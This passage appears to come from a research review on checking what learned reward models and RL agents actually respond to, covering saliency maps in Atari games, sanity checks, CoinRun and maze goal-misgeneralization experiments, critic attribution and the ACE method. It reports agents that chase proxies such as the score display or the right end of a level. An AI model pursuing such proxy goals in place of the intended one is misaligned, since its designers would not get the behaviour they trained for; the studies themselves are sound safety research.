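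In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) describes the reverse of the TwoGoals result, in which the outputs were wrong and the policy was good. In *CriticHack*, a reward model that scores camera images continues to separate successes from failures, but a policy trained on it increasingly acts on the wrong object, for instance when instructed to open the middle drawer. Task success also rises, so the problem is not visible in either the model's accuracy or the policy's success rate. The accuracy figure masks the wrong-object failures because the model gives low scores to most of the failures it includes. The problem appeared with two reward models in simulation and on a physical robot. In all of these settings, scoring re-rendered images removed the increase in wrong-object failures without any extra labels.

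## Atari games: saliency maps checked by editing the game

Michaud and colleagues also learned rewards for two games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s console whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. For these games, they used the blur-based saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues instead of the gradient maps from their gridworld study.

### Two reward models and a score display

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The true reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues again fitted the learned reward by regression to expert play. The learned reward takes as input the four latest frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels.

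In Breakout, the predicted reward was most sensitive to the area around the ball. This is desirable, because a reward is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them, and there is no reward when it is far away. In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the score display.

Both games show the score at a fixed place on the screen, but the timing of its updates determined whether a network could use it. Seaquest updates the display in the same step that brings the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The network's input contains several frames, so it shows when the display changes. In Seaquest, the rule "output 1 if the display has just changed" is therefore right at every step, and the network doesn't have to read the digits. In Breakout, the same rule would miss every isolated reward and output 1 a step later, when there is no reward.

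Michaud and colleagues then removed the score display from both games and ran the reward models they had trained with the score visible. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times. The Seaquest model's output became far noisier, as one would expect from its saliency map. The researchers recommend removing the score display when testing reward-learning methods on Atari games, because a model that has access to the score may not need to learn anything complex about the game.

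They also used PPO to train policies for 10 million steps on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display. The returns below are in the game's true reward, and the last column divides the return from training on the learned reward by the return from training on the true reward.

| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
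| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

After the score was removed, the ratio rose in Seaquest, where the outputs had become noisier, and fell slightly in Breakout, where they had not changed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if noisier outputs meant a worse policy. Returns also fell for policies trained on the true reward, which a fault in the reward model cannot explain. Those policies may have done worse because the score was missing from their own input, or the training runs may have varied. The table gives only one figure per condition, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that the learned reward in Seaquest remained usable without its main cue, and that in both games the learned reward did much worse than the true one even with the score on screen.

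### Forty-six claims about trained agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested the kinds of conclusions researchers had been drawing for several years from saliency maps of Atari policies. The agents trained on the game's true reward, so the results concern policies and value functions, not reward models.

They first surveyed 90 papers and collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour, which came from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated a salient region as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For example, one group suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its training moves.

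Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One described a diver in Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy", but it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had or hadn't misunderstood something. Atrey and colleagues propose a template that makes such claims testable:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

Here $X$ is a set of objects or other concepts in the game, $R$ is a representation inside the network and $B$ is a behaviour. Many people believe that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it to hit the bricks at the top. In the template, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If the network recognises tunnels as such, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be salient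 too.

### Editing pixels and editing the game

An Atari game keeps an internal state, including object positions and the score, and draws each frame from it. The network receives only the frame. Saliency methods alter the frame after the game has drawn it, for example by blurring a patch, which usually produces an image the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead alter the state and let the game draw the new frame. They use ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set any part of the state.

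They distinguish three types of intervention by what else changes along with the pixels:

| Intervention | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | unchanged | unchanged | adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | unchanged | mirroring the brick wall |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | teleporting the agent |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" manipulation is one that unintentionally changes relevant things besides its target. For example, an experimenter might test whether an agent's moves depend on the displayed score by letting the agent collect more points. This also changes the board, so either change could explain a difference in the agent's moves. In ToyBox, the experimenter can change the displayed score without changing the board.

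Mirroring the wall changes the tunnel's position but keeps the concept of a tunnel, so it is the same kind of edit as moving the cheese out of its corner. An edit's type depends on the question, though. If the question is whether a network responds to absolute position, mirroring the wall changes the thing being tested.

### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran three tests on agents trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. For each edited state, they made one saliency map using gradients, one using blurring, and one by masking whole objects with the background colour.

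The Breakout test started from a frame in which a tunnel through the bricks was strongly salient. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. Its saliency weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right in that frame, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, in case saliency depended on the tunnel's position relative to them. The pattern still did not carry over. The original map supported, at most, the claim that a tunnel in that part of the screen mattered, not that tunnels matter in general.

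This result is weaker evidence about the agent's play than about the saliency maps. The test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so an agent that also aimed at relocated tunnels could have produced the same result if its network processed them differently.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the score display was often as salient as the agent's own figure. The game is deterministic, so one possible explanation is that the agent had learned a lookup table from scores to moves. The score would then be a cue to position in time, because it indicates how far the agent is along a memorised route.

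Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by between 1 and 20 at every step

The results cover the first 1,000 steps of play, averaged over 50 samples. All four edits changed the total reward over time, typically because the agent died early, and performance suffered most when the numbers no longer ran in order. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time in nearly the same way under every edit as in the unedited game.

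If saliency measured the display's influence on play, larger changes in saliency should have accompanied larger changes in reward. For the object maps, the correlation ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four edits. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the smallest is insignificant. Either way, even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. For the blur maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

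The saliency maps correctly marked the score display as important, since editing it changed how well the agent played. But they could not show how the agent used the score, or which edits would harm its play most.

The last test checked whether Amidar's enemies were more salient when they were close to the agent, as they seemed to be. That pattern would fit an agent that has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance. The correlation was −0.275 for one enemy, which became more salient as it approached, and 0.119 for another, which became less salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

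In the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. Moving the enemies removed most of this relation, and only one of the five correlations remained significant, at −0.126. Something else that varied with distance during ordinary play was probably responsible. The test is limited because moving an enemy changes its place on the screen as well as its distance from the agent. An agent may also be good at avoiding enemies even when saliency doesn't track their distance.

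### Why a salient region is weak evidence

Atrey and colleagues conclude, as Michaud and colleagues did, that saliency maps should be used to suggest hypotheses. There are several separate reasons for this advice, and solving one problem would not solve the others.

Gradient maps show only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so they can miss a cue completely. Suppose a reward model counts the pixels that have just changed in the score display, divides by 5 and caps the result at 1. If a new score alters 20 pixels, the output is 1. Changing any one of those pixels slightly leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero across the display, even though erasing all 20 changes would lower the output to 0.

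Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, demonstrate a related failure in a system whose workings they know completely. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through and that reproduces the screens of 64 games exactly. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon. But the cannon's position is a whole number, so the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, and a map based on it would suggest that the joystick has no effect. A smoothed version of the calculation corrects this, placing the entire gradient for a push to the right on the cannon. Researchers can use the system to check a map against a known mechanism, which is impossible for most neural networks, but Maier and colleagues have not yet used it to rank saliency methods or to study a trained agent.

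Blurring and masking avoid the problem of small changes but produce unnatural images. A network's output on a smudged frame may reflect the smudge more than the missing object. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, which is a method of dividing responsibility for an output among parts of the input. The scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. The argument concerns language models, but it also applies to blurred game frames.

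The same problem affects the usual way of scoring explanations of agents. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and treating a larger drop in performance as a sign of a more faithful explanation. Some of that drop may come from the hole left in the image. Editing the game state is a better test, but it can still produce screens that no agent will have seen in training. For example, ToyBox can draw an Amidar screen that shows a score of 3,000 at the start of play.

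One region can also stand for several concepts. In Amidar, the agent might use the score display to detect that the score has risen, to tell how much of the game has passed, or to match a particular number with a particular move. A saliency map would highlight the same pixels in all three cases.

Pong, a simple table-tennis game, is a clearer case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes saliency maps of Pong agents that highlight the ball and both paddles, which a competent player would need to watch. But the computer-controlled opponent always moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so that paddle is a good indicator of where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle, which researchers could see only when they hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

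Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a later counterpart to ToyBox, to make such changes easy. It runs the original games and overwrites single cells of their memory. One Pong variation reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. This doesn't make the game harder, because the opponent is not about to hit the ball, but agents that use the opponent's paddle as a guide begin to miss.

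They extended the approach to more than 200 variations of over 30 games, most of them simplifications. On 15 games, they compared agents with human players who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes. The humans did better on 13 of the simplified versions than on the originals. IMPALA, the deep learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. This comparison rules out the explanation that the new versions are harder, but it does not identify the shortcut in each game. Some agents may have failed only because the screen looked unfamiliar. The Pong result is more specific because the edit targets one suspected cue.

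Finally, a saliency map of a network's output does not show how behaviour will change. For a policy, a small change in the action scores may or may not change the chosen action, and its effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps. In Amidar, play deteriorated while saliency barely changed. A reward model affects behaviour through a policy trained on it, and that training can succeed at least partly even when the model's outputs are distorted, as it did in Seaquest and TwoGoals.

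*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that most of them, including every gradient-based one, measure association relative to some reference distribution. According to the survey, they reveal the causal effect of changing a feature only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

### Does the map depend on the network at all?

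*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic doubt about saliency maps for image classifiers. Some closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without a trained network. The paper proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, either layer by layer or all at once, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels, and compares its maps with the first network's. If a method produces much the same map in either comparison, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned.

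Plain gradients and GradCAM, which measures gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, failed both on its own and when combined with GradCAM. Some other methods were harder to judge. For example, maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several layers had been randomized. The positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, but someone who looked only at the picture would have missed the change.

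Michaud and colleagues cite these results to support using plain gradients, and guided GradCAM was among the methods that performed poorly on their reward models. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later applied the random-weights test to game-playing agents, using 1,000 states from each game.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the tests themselves, finding that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. When each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Failing on one dataset is therefore not enough to reject a method.

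Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the trained network, not that anyone has interpreted it correctly. Atrey and colleagues used a gradient method that passes, but when they moved the enemies in Amidar, its maps did not change with the enemies' distance from the player.

### The case for maps

The main argument for saliency maps is that they are quick to compute and can point to things nobody thought of. A gradient map takes one backward pass through the network and needs no access to the game's code. Nadaf reports that, in a language reward model, attributing a score to the model's internal components took about 10 seconds per pair of responses, while testing the components by intervention took about 30 minutes. The two methods gave different answers, so attribution can't replace intervention, but researchers can run it far more often.

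In Seaquest, the saliency map helped narrow down what to edit. A reward model's input has 28,224 pixel values, which an experimenter could edit in too many ways to test them all. The map highlighted a small strip of the screen, and removing the score confirmed the suspicion that the reward model relied on it.

Even a poorly supported interpretation of a saliency map can turn out to be useful. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from their maps of a Pong agent that it paid attention to little besides its own paddle and had overfitted to its particular opponent. Atrey and colleagues list this among the untested claims. The later experiments with altered opponents support the overfitting claim, but they used other agents, whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

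In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to turn saliency maps into measurements. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average it over a fixed set of inputs and express the result as a share of the total. Comparing agents on the same inputs reduces the influence of an object's size or colour, because these are the same for every agent. They repeat their main analyses with other saliency methods and check the results against behaviour.

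In Breakout, they compared four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which choose actions by estimating their future reward, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. They then changed the bricks' colour and measured

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}},$$

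where $r$ is the average reward over 10 episodes. The first two kinds of agent lost nearly everything, with $\Delta r$ approaching −1, while the other two were almost unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of them.

This is better evidence than a striking picture of one frame, because the totals distinguished the agents that would fail from those that would not. But the totals are evidence only about objects and don't show what the agents do with them. An agent that aims at tunnels and one that has memorised a sequence of brick patterns could both have a high share for bricks, and both could fail when the colour changes.

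In another experiment by Beylier and colleagues, a simulated arm has to press whichever of four coloured buttons a screen indicates. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agents' outputs depended more on the arm's joint and force signals than on the camera image. They compare this to muscle memory, since an agent that has learned where each button is has little need to see it. When they trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, the buttons in the image had significantly more influence on the agents' outputs.

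The agents with moving buttons also scored much lower, −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differ in skill as well as in what they rely on. A more direct test would move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and check whether it presses where they used to be.

Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs someone to label the objects in advance and may obscure relations such as distance and speed. The difficulty with relations matters for positional cues because the signed offset between a spoon and a mouth, for example, has no pixels of its own. A reward that tracks the offset and one that tracks the distance could therefore give both objects the same shares. The evidence is also narrow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most experiments on saliency maps for agents have used Atari games, where the screen layout hardly varies from one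 episode to the next.

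## CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

An agent that always sees the same screen layout can succeed by memorising it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the platform game CoinRun to measure how far agents rely on memory. The agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right. Touching any of the enemies, saws or lava in between ends the episode. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

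The level generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. It has about four billion seeds, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. Agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the better of their two network designs generalised almost perfectly by this measure, completing about 98% of both the training levels and new ones.

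### Varied layouts, fixed goal

The generator also puts the coin at the far right in the test levels. As in the maze example, testing on these new levels therefore cannot show whether the learned reward tracks the coin or its position.

Varying the layout removes some positional cues. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent on only 100 levels and found that its value function rose smoothly through each level. This suggested that the network had memorised how many steps were left, a cue to position in time. The features behind the value estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Memorised timing is useless in an unfamiliar level, and agents trained on 100 levels completed only 62% to 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99%, but the rule "the coin is at the far right" still holds in all of those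 levels.

Recent work with CoinRun mostly varies features other than the coin's position. *ARROW* (2026) trains agents on a series of CoinRun variants that remove the background, restrict the visual themes, change how objects are drawn or stop the camera from following the agent. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and scores how well they generalise to 500 unseen levels, but a high score would not show whether an agent was looking for the coin.

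Cobbe and colleagues also made a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random across larger levels. An agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them all, so always heading right would not be enough.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible location. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They were trained on the game's own reward, so the results concern the policy and value function, not a reward model.

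Other agents behave the same way. In the blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, about the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) report that the model published by Hilton and colleagues also went to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents still headed for the end after training on almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used.

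Both goals fit the training levels, so the reward alone doesn't explain why agents learn to go right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, moving right is a simple rule that works without recognising a coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced this problem, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read its graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins grew, and suggested that these agents may have learned that the task was more complicated than going right but were not yet skilled enough to do it.

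Shah and colleagues moved the coin more often but less far, placing it uniformly over the last 20% of the level during training. The agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, so they weren't following a rule such as "go to the last fifth of the level", which would miss a coin in the middle. They could still have learned to go right until a coin comes into view and then go to it, because they start at the left and see most of the level on the way. Testing that would require levels in which the coin starts behind the agent.

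Neither 2% nor 20% is a general threshold. The two experiments used different algorithms and networks, and in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, varying the goal's position over a small range was not enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies what happens when levels that distinguish the goal from its usual position are even rarer.

### Coins collected by accident

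A randomly placed coin is often on the agent's route, so even an agent that ignores coins will collect many. To measure this, Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. If an agent collects 55 coins in 100 levels when they are visible and 50 when they are invisible, seeing the coin accounts for only 5 of the 55. Using the same agent for both figures matters because its skill at surviving and climbing also affects how many coins it touches by chance.

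In their experiment, agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the visible coin may have had a small effect. Shah and colleagues found that agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, averaged over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. These results suggest that the coin had little or no influence on where the agents went.

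Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a simpler baseline, a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. With the coin in random locations, the script collected 55.50% of coins and a normally trained agent collected 59.13%. They tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels, so the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise. The cause is unclear, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent collects more coins only because it survives longer, since the script has no rule for avoiding monsters or lava.

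The researchers checked their explanation by watching the agent play. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. This supports their explanation, but a few episodes cannot show that the coin had no effect in the others. Making the coin invisible would have been a more direct test because it would have kept the agent's skill constant.

Scores on ordinary levels need a baseline too. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points. Random play averaged 3.28, so it reached the coin in about a third of levels. Agents given a short training run scored 5.72 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they scored 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play. A comparison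 between visible and invisible coins would therefore need the same method of choosing actions in both conditions.

Researchers usually rescale CoinRun scores with 5 as the minimum and 10 as the maximum, as in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026). According to Keshari, this minimum comes from policies trained with their observations masked out. An agent that sees nothing can therefore complete about half of the ordinary levels, presumably by moving and jumping to the right.

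### The critic and the end wall

An agent trained with PPO has a policy and a critic, which in CoinRun share most of one neural network. The critic is closer to a learned reward than the policy is, because training fits it to the rewards that the agent goes on to collect. PPO uses it to judge actions. In the simplest version, the judgement after one step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

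where $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ the critic's estimate. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action more likely. After training, the policy chooses actions without using the critic's output.

In an ordinary level, a correct critic's output rises towards the end, where the coin is, just as it rises towards the cheese in the maze. To find out whether the coin or the end of the level caused the rise, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

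The critic was therefore wrong about levels where the coin had moved. If the agent has already passed the coin and won't turn back, the correct value at the end wall is close to 0.

Langosco and colleagues also made gradient saliency maps of the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too. The researchers considered only the size of the effects because their direction was hard to interpret, with saws sometimes appearing to raise the value. They concluded that the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of 950 images is better evidence because it measures how the output differs when a coin is present, but it is an average and could hide effects that cancel out across images.

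The end wall is also the furthest point to the right, so an agent that runs to it could be seeking a wall or just moving right. To separate these explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. In a typical episode, however, the critic's output peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually is in training. A policy that sought the states with the highest value would have stayed there or come back.

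The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but the critic's output was highest at the end wall, and the policy moved right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference between critic and policy to different inductive biases. One possible reason is that the two networks have different tasks. Moving right is a good action almost everywhere in a level, so the policy doesn't need a landmark. The critic has to estimate how far away the reward is, and the end wall is a large, reliable sign that it is close.

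### Reading a goal off the critic

The critic did not correct the policy because the wall was solid throughout training, so the agent could never walk through it. Suppose the value is 9.5 in front of the wall and 7 behind it. Walking through would take more than one step, but treating it as one, with the training discount of $\gamma = 0.999$, gives $\delta = 0.999 \times 7 - 9.5 \approx -2.5$, so training would have discouraged the move if the agent had been able to make it. PPO adjusts the policy only on the basis of states that the agent visits. In the states it visits in CoinRun's training levels, going to the coin, going to the wall and going right are all good strategies.

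Even a perfect critic could be misleading. If a policy always ran right and a critic predicted its rewards correctly in every level, the value would be high when a coin lay directly in the agent's path and low once the agent had passed it. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that the agent was seeking the coin, but the critic would only be predicting how much reward the policy would collect, not what the policy responds to. Langosco and colleagues likewise note that a mismatch between the critic and the policy could lead to the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

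The gap should be smaller in agents such as DQN, where a faulty estimate of future reward can immediately change the action. The permeable-wall result applies most clearly to agents with a separate policy.

The critic also provides only indirect evidence about reward models. The wall helps the critic well before the agent reaches the coin, whereas a reward model only has to recognise the final step. But the wall is also visible at that step, so a reward model could still learn to depend on it.

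### Attribution and model editing

A year before the moved-coin experiments, Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun critic and found that it responded positively to coins. The agent they studied failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They measured how much the features in a hidden layer contributed to the critic's value estimate, rather than mapping its sensitivity to single pixels.

Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Each activation's contribution is

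$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x).$$

The formula increases all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. The contributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the activations into a few features, several of which corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies. Coins usually contributed positively to the value, and enemies negatively.

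They checked some of these features by editing the network. If a feature corresponds to a direction $v$ among the activations, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves the others unchanged. Removing the saw feature raised the share of levels the agent failed because of saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised failures due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Each test used 10,000 levels.

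The researchers also made the saws invisible, much as Langosco and colleagues later did with the coin. The unedited agent then failed 32.20% of levels because of saws. The edit had increased these failures by only about 40% as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws besides the feature that attribution had found.

The published edits covered hazards but not the coin. Removing the coin feature would have been a useful test of the agent's goal. If the agent had still completed ordinary levels, that would have suggested that its policy did not need the feature.

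When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same attribution method to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value. In ordinary levels, one feature appeared to detect coins, but in the altered levels, coins were spread over several features that also picked up saws or coloured ground. In one episode they followed step by step, the value may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the right-hand wall came into view.

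Hilton and colleagues had already described how correlations in the levels could distort attributions. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so the network can divide credit between them in different ways. In their example, the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end becomes visible. The first two rows below use their numbers, and the third adds a network that responds only to the wall.

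| Effect of coin | Effect of wall | Both visible | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks are equally accurate in training. An attribution on an ordinary level could distinguish the third network from the other two, but a positive contribution from the coin would not show how the network responds to a wall with no coin beside it. The table is also based on the assumption that the network detects a coin equally well anywhere, which may be false. In one ordinary level, Hilton and colleagues saw the value jump from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin. Because the agent is always at the centre of the image and the coin is always to its right, no training image had a coin in its left half.

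In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out limits to the attribution analysis. The published model had been trained on the original CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed in the top left corner. The moved-coin levels came from a later version that doesn't, so they were unfamiliar in more than one way. The analysis also used the altered levels to select features, so it could have left out a coin feature that still had a weaker effect. And if the coin did contribute less, the network might have failed to detect it, or the detection might not have affected the value. These objections don't affect the observation that agents run past the coin.

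### Learning two rewards and asking which is right

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that uses explicit learned rewards. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first receives images from ordinary levels, labelled to show which situations brought a reward. The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and records the first 50 steps of each without any reward information.

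From these data, ACE produces two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues don't explain the calculation in detail because the algorithm is proprietary, but they say it uses unlabelled data and diversification. DivDis, a published method of this kind, trains several outputs that all fit the labelled data while penalising them for making similar predictions on the unlabelled data. In CoinRun, the two candidates' predictions can differ on levels where the coin has been moved.

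A person then looks at two images, one that scores highly under each candidate reward, and gives a single bit of feedback by choosing the correct reward. The agent trains on that reward for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins. A "prudent" version skips this feedback and maximises the average of the two rewards.

| Agent | Coins collected, random locations |
|---|---|
| Scripted movement to the right | 55.50% |
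| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, because that agent beats the script by 16.20 points, while the standard agent beats it by 3.63. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If the standard agent's lead comes only from avoiding hazards, its advantage from recognising coins is zero and the ratio is undefined. The gain of 12.57 points over the standard agent is easier to interpret. Examples of play also suggest that the goal changed. In the level where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

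The comparison does not control for practice, because the ACE agents had extra training in levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. Training another agent for the same 100,000 steps on the candidate reward for reaching the end would show how much of the gain came from practice. The evidence also covers only one game, with two obvious candidate rewards, one of which was right, and a person's choice between two rewards cannot help if both are wrong.

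ACE needs images of levels in which the coin has moved, though it doesn't need reward labels for them. Its users must therefore already suspect that the goal's position matters, or have data in which that position happens to vary. Langosco and colleagues could reduce the problem by ordinary training when they had such levels and a true reward to train on. ACE would be most useful when there are many images of new situations but few reward labels.

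The best ACE agent still missed 28% of coins. Armstrong and colleagues show high-scoring images for both rewards but report no systematic test of the chosen reward on images with the coin moved or removed. It is therefore unclear how many misses came from errors in the reward and how many from the agent's limited skill.

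## Mazes with the cheese in the corner

A CoinRun agent can do well by always heading right, but no single direction works in a maze. Langosco and colleagues based their maze game, in which the cheese is always in the top right corner, on a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the start in the bottom left to that corner, and it may go left or down on the way.

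They trained an agent with PPO in 100,000 of these mazes, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent still navigated well, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner. Like the later maze studies, this one tested a policy trained on true rewards and did not test a reward model.

### Moving the cheese within a region

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top right, up to 16 squares wide. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

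In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later tested 15 of these networks, one for each region width from 1 to 15. The networks with widths 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The other 13 sometimes did, but all of them were less likely to go to the cheese the further it lay from the corner, even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance to it. This was true even of the network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region, which is 36% of the 25 × 25 grid.

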